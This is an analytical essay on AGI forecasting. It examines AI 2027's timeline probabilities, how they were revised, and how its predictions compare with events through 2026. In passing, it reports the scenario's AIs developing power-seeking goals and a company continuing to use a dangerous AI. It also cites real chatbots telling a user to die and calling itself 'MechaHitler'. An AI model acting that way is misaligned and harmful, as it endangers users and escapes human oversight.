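The wording of a question can affect people's estimates more than what they have just read or heard. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, cites an earlier survey in which changing the wording changed the estimated probability of human extinction by 2100 by a factor of 750,000. Researchers measuring a scenario's effect on readers must therefore ask every group the question in the same words, because differences in wording could easily hide the effect or create a false one.

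No experiment seems to have compared people who read *AI 2027* with people who saw only its main forecasts, so the claim that its detail leads readers to overestimate its probability is an inference from research on floods, heart attacks and Cold War diplomacy. The inference is reasonable because the story has the features that produced errors in those studies: strong causal links, believable motives and few details that don't fit. But its readers also have hundreds of pages of supporting research available, and some may raise their estimates because they find the arguments good. An experiment could separate these influences by giving one group the bare forecasts, a second the forecasts and the research, and a third the full story, then asking all three for the same probabilities.

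The same experiment could include a group that reads RAND's eight vignettes and estimates the chance of each, along with the chance that none of them happens. Tetlock's results suggest that these estimates would add up to too much, and that specialists in AI policy might do worst. The Harvard survey suggests that specialists might do better, because people who knew more about the subject changed their estimates less. Both findings may be right, because Tetlock's specialists were inventing detailed futures themselves, while the Harvard audience was listening to someone else's arguments.

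## What do the probabilities in each kind of scenario refer to?

A probability in an AGI scenario can refer to a date, a single event or a whole story, and readers often mistake one for another. Kokotajlo and his co-authors gave probabilities for when AI would reach certain abilities and for a few other parts of *AI 2027*, but none for the whole plot or for either ending. Pavel and colleagues gave no probabilities for RAND's eight futures.

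### What AI 2027 put numbers on

Many of the numbers in *AI 2027* aren't probabilities. For example, the figure for the computing used to train Agent-1 is the amount the team thinks a leading company would use if events went this way. Most of the probabilities are in the research supplements. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would develop a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. By their definition, the company could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 such AIs for every research engineer it employs, and each would finish tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. In the story, a company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027.

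The forecasters used two models. One extended METR's trend in the length of tasks AIs can complete. The other estimated when AI would reach top scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, and added time for skills the test doesn't cover. Each forecaster then adjusted the results for things outside the models, such as geopolitics and the economy. The table gives their median dates, with FutureSearch's forecasters combined.

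| Forecaster | Task-length model | RE-Bench model | Overall forecast | 80 percent interval for the overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2027 | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Lifland and Jurkovic say only that every forecast gives 2027 "a substantial chance", without stating a percentage. An 80 percent interval leaves a 10 percent chance of an earlier date and 10 percent of a later one, so all three overall forecasts gave a superhuman coder at least a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The chance was below 50 percent in each, because all three medians were later. FutureSearch's figure was probably not far above 10 percent. Marcus quoted a 50 percent chance from one of the forecasts, which fits Jurkovic's RE-Bench model but not Jurkovic's overall forecast.

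In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland said that for the rest of the story, the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the largest questions. These included timing, whether the AIs would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved. The team then had to fill in details that it knew were individually unlikely. To choose the AIs' ultimate goals, for instance, it listed several hypotheses and used the most likely one. In the story, the AIs come to value things that are useful for almost any goal, such as resources, for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving this a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

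These figures set a ceiling on the probability that the race ending happens as written. In Lifland's overall forecast, a superhuman coder had less than a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If the AIs' goals don't depend on when the AIs arrive, the chance of both the date and the goals being right was below 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. Requiring the theft of Agent-2, the committee's decision and everything else in the plot to happen too would lower it further. The team never published such a calculation, but it follows from numbers Lifland gave.

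Lifland said about the endings only that the team thought the race more likely than the slowdown and that its members would give different figures. This doesn't show whether they thought the race slightly more likely or ten times more likely. The team included a second ending partly out of worry that having only one would make it seem more confident than it was. The team did publish probabilities for *AI 2040*, including 3 to 15 percent for Plan A, but these refer to broad policies, not the events of the story.

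### How 2027 could be the likeliest year and still be unlikely

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are usually *right-skewed*, which means that on a graph they have a high peak on the left and a long tail to the right. This is because AGI can't arrive in the past, so a forecaster writing in 2025 could assign probability to only a couple of years before 2027 but to many decades after it. The peak is the mode, and the long tail makes the median later than the mode.

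In Lifland's revised RE-Bench model, from May 2025, the most likely years for the arrival of a superhuman coder were 2027 and 2028, with about equal probability. The median was March 2030, and there was a 10 percent chance of a date after 2095.

Much of the skew comes from the way the forecasters described delays. They estimated, for instance, how long AI would take to go from managing moderately large software projects to handling very large ones. Lifland's 80 percent interval was from half a month to 18 months, measured at the rate of progress in 2024. He used a *lognormal* distribution, in which the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. The median is then the geometric mean of the two ends, √(0.5 × 18), or 3 months. The mode is given by:

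mode = median × e^(−σ²)

Here σ measures the spread of the logarithms, and this interval implies a σ of about 1.4. The mode is therefore about 0.4 months, while the average delay is about 8 months. Two people with the same belief could therefore give different answers: less than two weeks if asked for the single most likely delay, and three months if asked for a date with an even chance of being met. The model adds up several delays like this one, so the total is skewed too.

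The year in the title of *AI 2027* began as Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which had been 2027 since December 2022, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In February 2025 he moved his median to 2028, mainly because he found the argument behind the RE-Bench model convincing. The most likely year was still 2027, and the team kept the story set in that year. Lifland's median for AGI at publication was 2031.

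Few readers knew this, and on 22 November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added their note about the mode and the medians to the top of the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings". Misunderstandings continued when the team published a new model the next month. The *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The AI Futures Project complained that this article and several others compared the old mode with new medians. Some articles also credited Kokotajlo with dates that the model's website had calculated from Lifland's settings, which were the default.

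The mistake made the change look bigger than it was. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years from his median at publication but an apparent delay of about three and a half from 2027. The team conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. That was a serious omission for a work with a year in its title, since most people will assume the authors expect the event that year.

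### How the forecasts have changed since

The team has since forecast several different milestones, and their dates aren't interchangeable. An *Automated Coder* is an AI so good at programming that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* is an AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The team now uses a stricter definition of AGI, an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The dates below are medians, except in the last row.

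| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| AGI | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| AGI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Automated Coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| Automated Coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated Coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | end of 2028 | later than 2028 |
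| Superhuman AI Researcher | November 2026 | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

The dates got later through 2025. Kokotajlo put this down to better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could fully automate coding. The old model also contained a programming error that exaggerated this speedup and made its median about nine months too early.

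The forecasters' personal medians for AGI hardly moved when the new model came out. Lifland had already taken the model's early results into account in November, and he thought its later stages were too slow because it left out automation in chip design and the wider economy. A change in a model's output therefore doesn't always mean a change in its author's forecast.

In the spring of 2026, the forecast dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed enough by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the task length he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. *AI 2027 Update* reports that the more cautious forecasters at FutureSearch moved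 only from 2032 to 2031. The update's chart uses median forecasts for superhuman coders as a proxy for AGI, which the AI Futures Project forecasts separately and expects later.

By August the team had a new method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version shows how much the date depends on judgment. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He expected an Automated Coder to make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that is 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees suggested a doubling time nearer 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the longer figure partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt.

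This method and two others gave similar dates. Lifland and colleagues called that a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust, though methods can also agree because they share a mistaken assumption. Less than three months later, the team changed its forecasts substantially, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly due to AI. Even the team's most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would have so large an effect by then.

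In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, and the August forecasts assumed that development would go as fast as was technically feasible. A forecast of what will actually happen would also have to include the chance of a slowdown. If a milestone had a 60 percent chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there was a 20 percent chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance of it arriving that year would be 48 percent.

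According to the November post's title, the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all". The new evidence makes the story's schedule more probable, but it is much less informative about whether the AIs will have the goals the story gives them or whether a committee will ignore the warning signs.

### The case for leaving probabilities out

Forecasters' revisions to their own AGI predictions give some support to people who think they should not put numbers on AGI at all. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 at the end of 2022. Yudkowsky once predicted a 90 percent chance of human-level AI between 2005 and 2025, with the probability peaking in 2018. He later called this "complete gibberish" and asked where he had got the numbers. The economist John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that on some matters there is no scientific basis for calculating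 any probability.

Most institutes that publish scenario sets treat AGI as a case of deep uncertainty. A figure such as 12 percent might make a guess look like a measurement.

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings paper on imagining future threats from AI, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) point out that people tend to round small probabilities down to zero. Before the September 11 attacks, American agencies received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but thought the plot highly unlikely and didn't act. The alternative is what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls *possibilistic thinking*, which means considering how bad an event would be and setting aside how likely it is.

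Working through a scenario can teach people useful things, however likely the scenario is. In 2001, American officials took part in Dark Winter, an exercise about a smallpox attack. They discovered that hospitals had no spare capacity for a sudden rush of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Fixing these weaknesses would help in other emergencies, even if no one ever released smallpox.

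An exact probability is also unnecessary when the possible disaster is large enough. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion to prevent $100 billion of damage. The spending is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 1 percent, so officials who agree on that much can agree to pay, even if they disagree about whether the chance is 5 or 40 percent.

Skipping that step is dangerous. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the "one percent doctrine", under which a government must treat a threat as certain if there is a 1 percent chance that it is real. They blame the doctrine for the American government's excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes. Treating one unlikely threat as certain also takes attention away from other threats and can create new ones. In 1960, 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an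 attack was very unlikely. Planning for a surprise attack encourages a country to keep its missiles ready to launch at once, which makes an accidental war more likely.

Montgomery and Nelson support using scenarios, but they warn that leaving out probabilities doesn't stop officials from fixing on one scenario or treating some as more likely than others. Officials may do this for reasons that have little to do with evidence. President Clinton, for example, increased spending on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. Readers of RAND's eight futures will probably also find some more believable than others, and the set includes no probabilities they could use to check that impression.

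### How much accuracy do vague forecasts lose?

In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave an invasion of Cuba by exiles about a 30 percent chance of success. They wrote in their report to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected readers to take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were favourable, and he approved the Bay of Pigs invasion.

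*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with this story and then tests whether vague language generally loses useful information. It uses 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 in the forecasting tournament where Mellers and colleagues compared scenario training with probability training. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would explode a nuclear bomb by a certain date and how fast China's economy would grow.

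The participants gave their forecasts as percentages, and the researchers rounded these into the broad categories that foreign policy analysts commonly use. Phrases such as "we judge" amount to two categories, likely and unlikely. Analysts who state low, moderate or high confidence use three. The guidelines for American intelligence analysts sort verbal expressions of probability into seven, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain".

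Rounding can make a forecast less accurate. If forecasts are rounded to the midpoints of three equal categories, 5 percent and 30 percent both become about 17 percent. For an event that happens 5 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 5 percent will have an average Brier score of about 0.095, while one who says 17 percent will have a worse score of about 0.12.

Friedman and colleagues found that all the coarser systems, including the one with seven categories, made the forecasts less accurate. Rounding could have improved the scores of overconfident people, who might say 2 percent when they should say 15, by moving them towards the middle of a category, but this benefit wasn't large enough to make up for the lost detail. The result didn't depend on very high or low probabilities, on questions that were about to close or on the scoring method. A broad range of forecasters could make finer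 distinctions than the categories allow.

Friedman and colleagues give good reason to doubt that numerical probabilities on complicated political questions are false precision. A set of scenarios with no likelihoods is even vaguer than their coarsest system, because it puts every scenario into one category, "possible". If its authors think some futures are more likely than others, they are probably withholding useful information. RAND, for example, asked its interviewees which outcome was most likely but didn't publish their answers.

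It is less clear how far the result applies to AGI. The tournament's organisers chose questions that judges could settle, and forecasters could learn from their results and from similar past events. Nobody has hundreds of settled questions about the arrival of AGI to learn from. The researchers also started with numbers and made them vaguer. Someone who can't tell 5 percent from 30 percent loses no information by saying "unlikely", and the researchers didn't test whether such a person does better by inventing a figure.

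### Do sets without numbers avoid judging probability?

Authors can't include every imaginable future, so they have to choose. Even those who choose scenarios for their impact, as RAND did, leave out enormous disasters they consider absurd. Leaving these out is a judgment of probability, even if nobody writes down a number. The Centre for Future Generations made many such judgments when it removed implausible combinations from its list, and it explained several of them, so a reader who disagrees with one of those can find it.

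Montgomery and Nelson's advice shows how such a judgment can go unnoticed. They recommend a "minimal rewrite of the future", which avoids heroic assumptions about technology, such as the idea that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", a runaway acceleration of technology. They present this as a guideline for writing useful scenarios, but it works only if the acceleration is very unlikely. An institute that had followed it in 2020 would have left out something close to what Lifland and his colleagues now expect in 2027. If the institute had instead stated a probability of, say, 2 percent, readers could have seen how confident it was, and it could have raised the figure as evidence came in.

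Decisions can also imply probabilities. Suppose a ministry reads five scenarios and considers a programme that costs £10 million and would save £100 million, but only if AI improves as fast as in the most extreme scenario. If the ministry cares only about the expected saving, it should pay when it thinks the chance of such fast progress is more than 10 percent. If it turns the programme down, it acts as though the chance is no more than 10 percent, even if nobody has discussed it. Some policies would be worthwhile in all five scenarios, and for those the ministry doesn't need to know the odds.

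The case for a set of scenarios sometimes relies on a probability too. Cass-Beggs and da Mota gave no likelihoods for their five Canadian scenarios, but they argued that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would be too high to ignore. That argument can persuade only an official who already thinks the chance is about 5 percent or more. Someone who thinks it is one in 10,000 needs a reason to raise that estimate, and a description of what superintelligence would do to Canada doesn't provide one.

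## How accurate have AI 2027 and similar scenarios been so far?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimated in February 2026 that AI had progressed about 65 percent as fast in 2025 as the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which gave that estimate, also judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on schedule. The group has since raised the estimate, and in November it concluded that AI was speeding up its own development earlier than in the scenario.

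### How the authors measure the pace

The *pace multiplier* is the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If a scenario has AI pass a test 12 months after publication and real AI takes 16 months, the multiplier is 12/16, or 0.75. A multiplier above 1 means real progress was faster than in the scenario.

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

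The method assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed. The multiplier can't show whether they are, so someone has to judge that first. If China never acts as it does in the scenario, for instance, changing the dates won't correct the mistake.

The headline figure comes from 15 numerical predictions. The team sorted them into categories and averaged the categories, which gave results between 58 and 66 percent. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule.

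An invented example shows how much the choice of averaging method can matter. Suppose the seven computing predictions have an average pace of 95 percent, and the other eight, in four categories of two, have an average of 55 percent. The mean of all 15 predictions is about 74 percent, but the mean of the five categories is 63 percent. The team prefers to average by category because it already expected companies to buy a lot of chips and was much less sure how capable an AI those chips would produce. A reader who had doubted the spending would have an equally sensible reason to average the predictions individually.

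The team raised its estimate to about 75 percent in July 2026 and gave a range of 70 to 90 percent in August. Faster progress may not explain the whole rise, because the list of predictions also changed. AI Futures Project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which was badly wrong, and the computing predictions for late 2025. It also left out a prediction about the computing budget of the largest Chinese company, for lack of data.

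### Which predictions came true?

The February grading found large differences between individual predictions.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual rate of revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading AI company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 |
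| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real bugs in software projects. The best score was 72 percent when the *AI 2027* story began, so the actual gain was only a small part of the predicted one. Respondents to a survey about AI in 2025 were also too optimistic, predicting a score of 88 percent by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81. They also underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by about half, a much bigger error than the one in *AI 2027*.

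*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside review, judged the benchmark prediction more favorably than AI 2027's authors did. It counted scores for which a model made many attempts at each problem and submitted the best one. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 82 percent at the end of September 2025, and the review concluded that the August predictions had come true about a month late. A commenter objected that even with these scores, AI had gained about two percentage points a month, while the scenario required three. AI 2027's authors later used the lower single-attempt score of 74.5 percent.

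A second benchmark changed before anyone could check the prediction. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would score 65 percent in mid-2025 on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. The test's makers then fixed some bugs and released a new version. Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 28 percent on the old version and 36 percent on the new one, while OpenAI's Operator fell from 38 percent to 31. On the new version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62 percent in September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70 percent in October. Those scores are close to the prediction, but nobody can say exactly how close because the test has changed.

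The company valuations show how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on when it is checked. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out, and the scenario had a leading company reaching $500 billion in about two months. OpenAI took up to six months. But a private company's official value moves in jumps, because it changes mainly when the company raises money or sells shares. By the spring of 2026, the *AI 2027* team thought valuations were roughly on schedule.

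AI company revenue is well above what *AI 2027* projected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion.

The close race between American companies matters more to the plot than any of these figures. In the story, OpenBrain is far enough ahead that one committee can decide whether to keep using a dangerous AI. If three companies were within two months of one another, two could carry on even if a committee at the third decided to stop. Some readers doubted that anyone could name a leader, since the companies were ahead in different areas.

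The team also commented on the story's descriptive predictions. Agents were impressive but unreliable, as predicted, and personal assistants struggled to find users. Coding agents worked more independently, though not especially often through Slack. The team admits that its account of how companies train models to follow written rules was an easy prediction, because it was already true at publication.

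Some of these grades are generous, or at least debatable. In the story, incidents as extreme as Google's Gemini telling a user to die have stopped by late 2025. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, called itself "MechaHitler". The authors list this as a potential counterexample, but their prediction excluded behaviour that users deliberately prompted, and they were unsure how far Grok's users were responsible.

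They also considered the prediction about bioweapons on track, because OpenAI and Anthropic had put their models into higher risk categories. A reader of AI Futures Project's blog replied that Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the need for the higher category. A company can take that precaution without evidence that its model would enable a terrorist to build a working weapon.

By August 2026, more of AI 2027 could be checked against events. The team thought its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but called the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. In that section the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, but the team saw no sign of this. AI 2027 did better in predicting that Chinese models would be about six months behind US ones, as by one measure the real gap was about seven months.

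AI 2027's largest numerical error was about public opinion. It predicted that AI would become much more prominent in a particular survey, but the survey showed no change. The team wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed far more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. They may be right, but if forecasters can replace a measure after it gives a bad result, their forecasts will rarely be judged wrong.

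### Which line was the prediction?

METR's *time horizon* is the length of the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. An AI with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds on 80 percent of tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

By the end of 2025, the 80 percent horizon for coding was growing either slightly faster than in *AI 2027* or much more slowly, depending on which version of the prediction is used. It grew 0.66 times as fast as the line on the team's published graph, which contained an error. The team then chose a central path from those in its April 2025 model that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the story, and the horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as that path.

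The corrected path shows what the model implied, so it is better for judging whether the authors understood the trend. But readers in 2025 saw only the graph, and anyone who planned around it would have expected too much. A later model from the same team would have given a pace between the two.

The gap between possible predictions widens with time. For the end of 2026, a central path from the old model has AI completing coding tasks that would take a person about three working weeks. A path that the team drew with its newer model, to match the same story, reaches tasks of about a year. An AI that could complete two-month tasks would be well ahead of the first path and well behind the second.

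All of these figures describe test problems, which are tidier than most work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared *AI 2027* with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes for their staff. At 80 percent success, the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend would suggest.

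Most of that gap comes from the difference between tests and real work. Naam estimated that the same models' horizons on METR's kind of test were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Dividing 111 by 33, or 114 by 41, gives about 3, so the scenario's forecast was roughly three times too high on the measure it used. If horizons double every four months, progress is about six months behind the scenario. The larger gap still matters because OpenBrain's AIs have to do real research. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration.

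### Is AI speeding up research as the story says?

The story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and its prediction of that speedup had the worst numerical result in February. *AI 2027* measures the speedup as how many times faster a company improves its software with AI's help than without it, and predicts it will reach 1.9 by the end of 2026. The team estimated that progress was at only about 17 percent of the predicted pace.

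That low figure came mainly from a mistake about the starting point. Suppose a scenario has the speed-up rising from 1.3 to 1.5 over nine months, but later estimates show that it rose from 1.1 to 1.3. The gain of 0.2 matches the scenario, but the measured pace is zero because the speed-up has only just reached the scenario's starting value. AI 2027 made a similar mistake. It was published before METR released a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them. The team thinks the grade is arguably too harsh, since it fairly measures how far the speed-up was behind schedule but is a poor guide to how fast it was changing.

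Estimates of the speed-up still varied widely in 2026. A later METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who relied on AI were reluctant to take part. In an internal survey that April, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 4 times. People judge this poorly, though, and the programmers in the earlier trial wrongly believed that AI had made them faster.

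In November the team reached a very different conclusion, using METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent 11 weeks examining data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and had interviewed about 15 employees. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the doubling in Anthropic's pace.

Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speed-up of 1.7 from AI alone. If the parts multiply, four-fifths of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. On this measure, reality was about five months ahead of the scenario, which doesn't reach that level until the spring of 2027.

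The 1.7 figure is ahead of a scenario that reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026 because the 1.9 applies only to software research, while the 1.7 applies to AI progress as a whole, which also depends on the supply of chips. If software and computing power normally contribute equally, as they do in Aschenbrenner's estimate, making software research 1.9 times as fast would make overall progress (1.9 + 1)/2, or 1.45, times as fast.

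The result depends heavily on METR's central estimate, but METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. If AI caused 80 percent of an acceleration of 1.4, its share would be 1.4^0.8, or about 1.3. By the same rough arithmetic, the story would still be ahead of reality.

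Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Many of the tasks had clear right answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work. Even so, METR's researchers saw data that nobody outside Anthropic had seen, and their estimate is better evidence than a survey of how productive employees feel.

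### What have outsiders found?

FutureSearch, which supplied some of the original forecasts, looked back at the scenario in April 2026 and found an "unnerving number of parallels". In the story, Agent-1 becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security flaws, though it had not been trained specifically to do this. Anthropic gave the model to only about 40 organisations, similarly to how OpenBrain keeps its best model to itself in the story's January 2027.

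The parallel about secrecy had looked weak two months earlier. A reader of the February grading pointed out that companies were releasing their best models within about a month, whereas OpenBrain holds its models back for longer in the story. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

Some of FutureSearch's other comparisons are loose. In the story's May 2027, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the American government's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. Both involve politics and safety, but in the story a leading company grows steadily closer to the government, while in reality the government tried to cut off a leading company until a judge blocked the move. FutureSearch acknowledges that it can't measure how many of a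 story's details were right or how close they came. A reader who looks for resemblances in a 50-page story will find many unless the dates and the standard for a match are fixed beforehand.

An independent online tracker avoids part of this problem by following a fixed list of 53 predictions. In the spring of 2026 it rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. Its headline figure was that 27 of the 53, or 51 percent, were on track or better. That share rises to 61 percent without the predictions that can't be tested yet, and to 87 percent if the "emerging" ones are also left out. The tracker also found that risks, such as AI hacking, were arriving earlier than in the scenario, while most predictions about general ability were late.

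Comparing *AI 2027* with other forecasts is more informative than any of these percentages. A forecast that is 25 percent too fast may still be the best one available, and Todd considers *AI 2027* among the most accurate of recent years. He found that most people had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026.

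Todd's overall verdict on *AI 2027* relies on its authors' own range of 70 to 90 percent, so it isn't an independent assessment. The forecasters were also answering different questions. *AI 2027* made few predictions about the benchmarks in use by 2026, and a fair ranking would need everyone to forecast the same things at the same time. Readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* raised this problem in 2025, after looking for rival predictions of the same scores and finding none.

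### How have the two earlier works done?

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, *What 2026 looks like*, was too slow on some developments and too fast on others. Chip export controls and AI's success at Diplomacy came years earlier than it predicted, so their pace multipliers would be well above 1. The wave of AI propaganda it predicted hasn't happened, so that prediction has no multiplier. The main pattern, which an average would hide, is that the essay was more accurate about AI's capabilities than about how people would use them.

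Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* has a similar record. His trend of roughly tenfold growth a year in effective computing power (chips and better algorithms combined) held up fairly well, though individual models were up to about three times above or below it. Spending on data centres grew faster than he expected. He also suggested that a large technology company might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure around then, but no single AI company had reached it.

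Leopold Aschenbrenner's clearest mistake in "Situational Awareness" was about open-weight models. He expected them to fall behind as leading companies kept their best methods secret. By mid-2026, models from DeepSeek and Alibaba were only a few months behind the best American ones, at a much lower price. The very best models are still proprietary, but a lead of a few months is far short of the lasting advantage he thought the United States would gain if its government protected AI companies' secrets. His predictions of AGI by 2027 and a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 could still come true.

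Both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* have been less accurate about China than about technology or money. Each predicted that the Chinese government would strongly back a race to AGI. By August 2026 there was little public sign of this, though secret programmes are hard to rule out. FutureSearch took the lack of news as a reason to expect China to play a smaller role in later events. Forecasters can extend trends in computing power from years of data, but they have no comparable data on the Chinese leadership's decisions.

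### How much should the grades change anyone's mind?

AI 2027 was graded by its own authors, who had to make many choices, such as which real company stands for OpenBrain. The February grading used OpenAI's revenue, but by September 2026 Anthropic's was larger. Using the best company for each item creates a composite that is ahead of any real company. However, the authors graded themselves more harshly than at least one outsider did, and they published their results in a spreadsheet that anyone can recalculate.

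A scenario's accuracy score depends on the scale used to measure each prediction, as well as on which predictions are included. Suppose a scenario predicts that a company's revenue will grow from $10 billion to $40 billion in a year, and actual revenue reaches $20 billion. The company has made a third of the predicted gain in dollars, but half of it in doublings (one out of two). Neither figure is the correct one, and an average of 15 predictions may involve several such choices of scale.

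The 15 predictions also amount to far fewer than 15 independent tests. A company that earns more is usually worth more and can buy more chips, so one surprise about demand for AI would change several grades at once. This makes the average grade less precise than 15 predictions would suggest.

A more basic problem is that a sceptic could have made many of the same predictions. Several readers of *Checking in on AI-2027* said they had expected much the same of 2025 and would disagree with the story only from 2027, when its AIs take over AI research. Suppose a reader thought the story's view of AI had a 20 percent chance of being right, and that events up to mid-2026 had an 80 percent chance of happening if it was right and 60 percent if it was wrong. Seeing those events should raise the 20 percent only to 25 percent. METR's finding could justify a larger change, because a sceptic would have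 been less likely to expect it.

The pace multiplier isn't a probability score either, and nobody could calculate a Brier score for most of these predictions, because they came without probabilities. *Introducing AI 2027* explained that the story would probably prove too fast, so a pace below 1 was expected.

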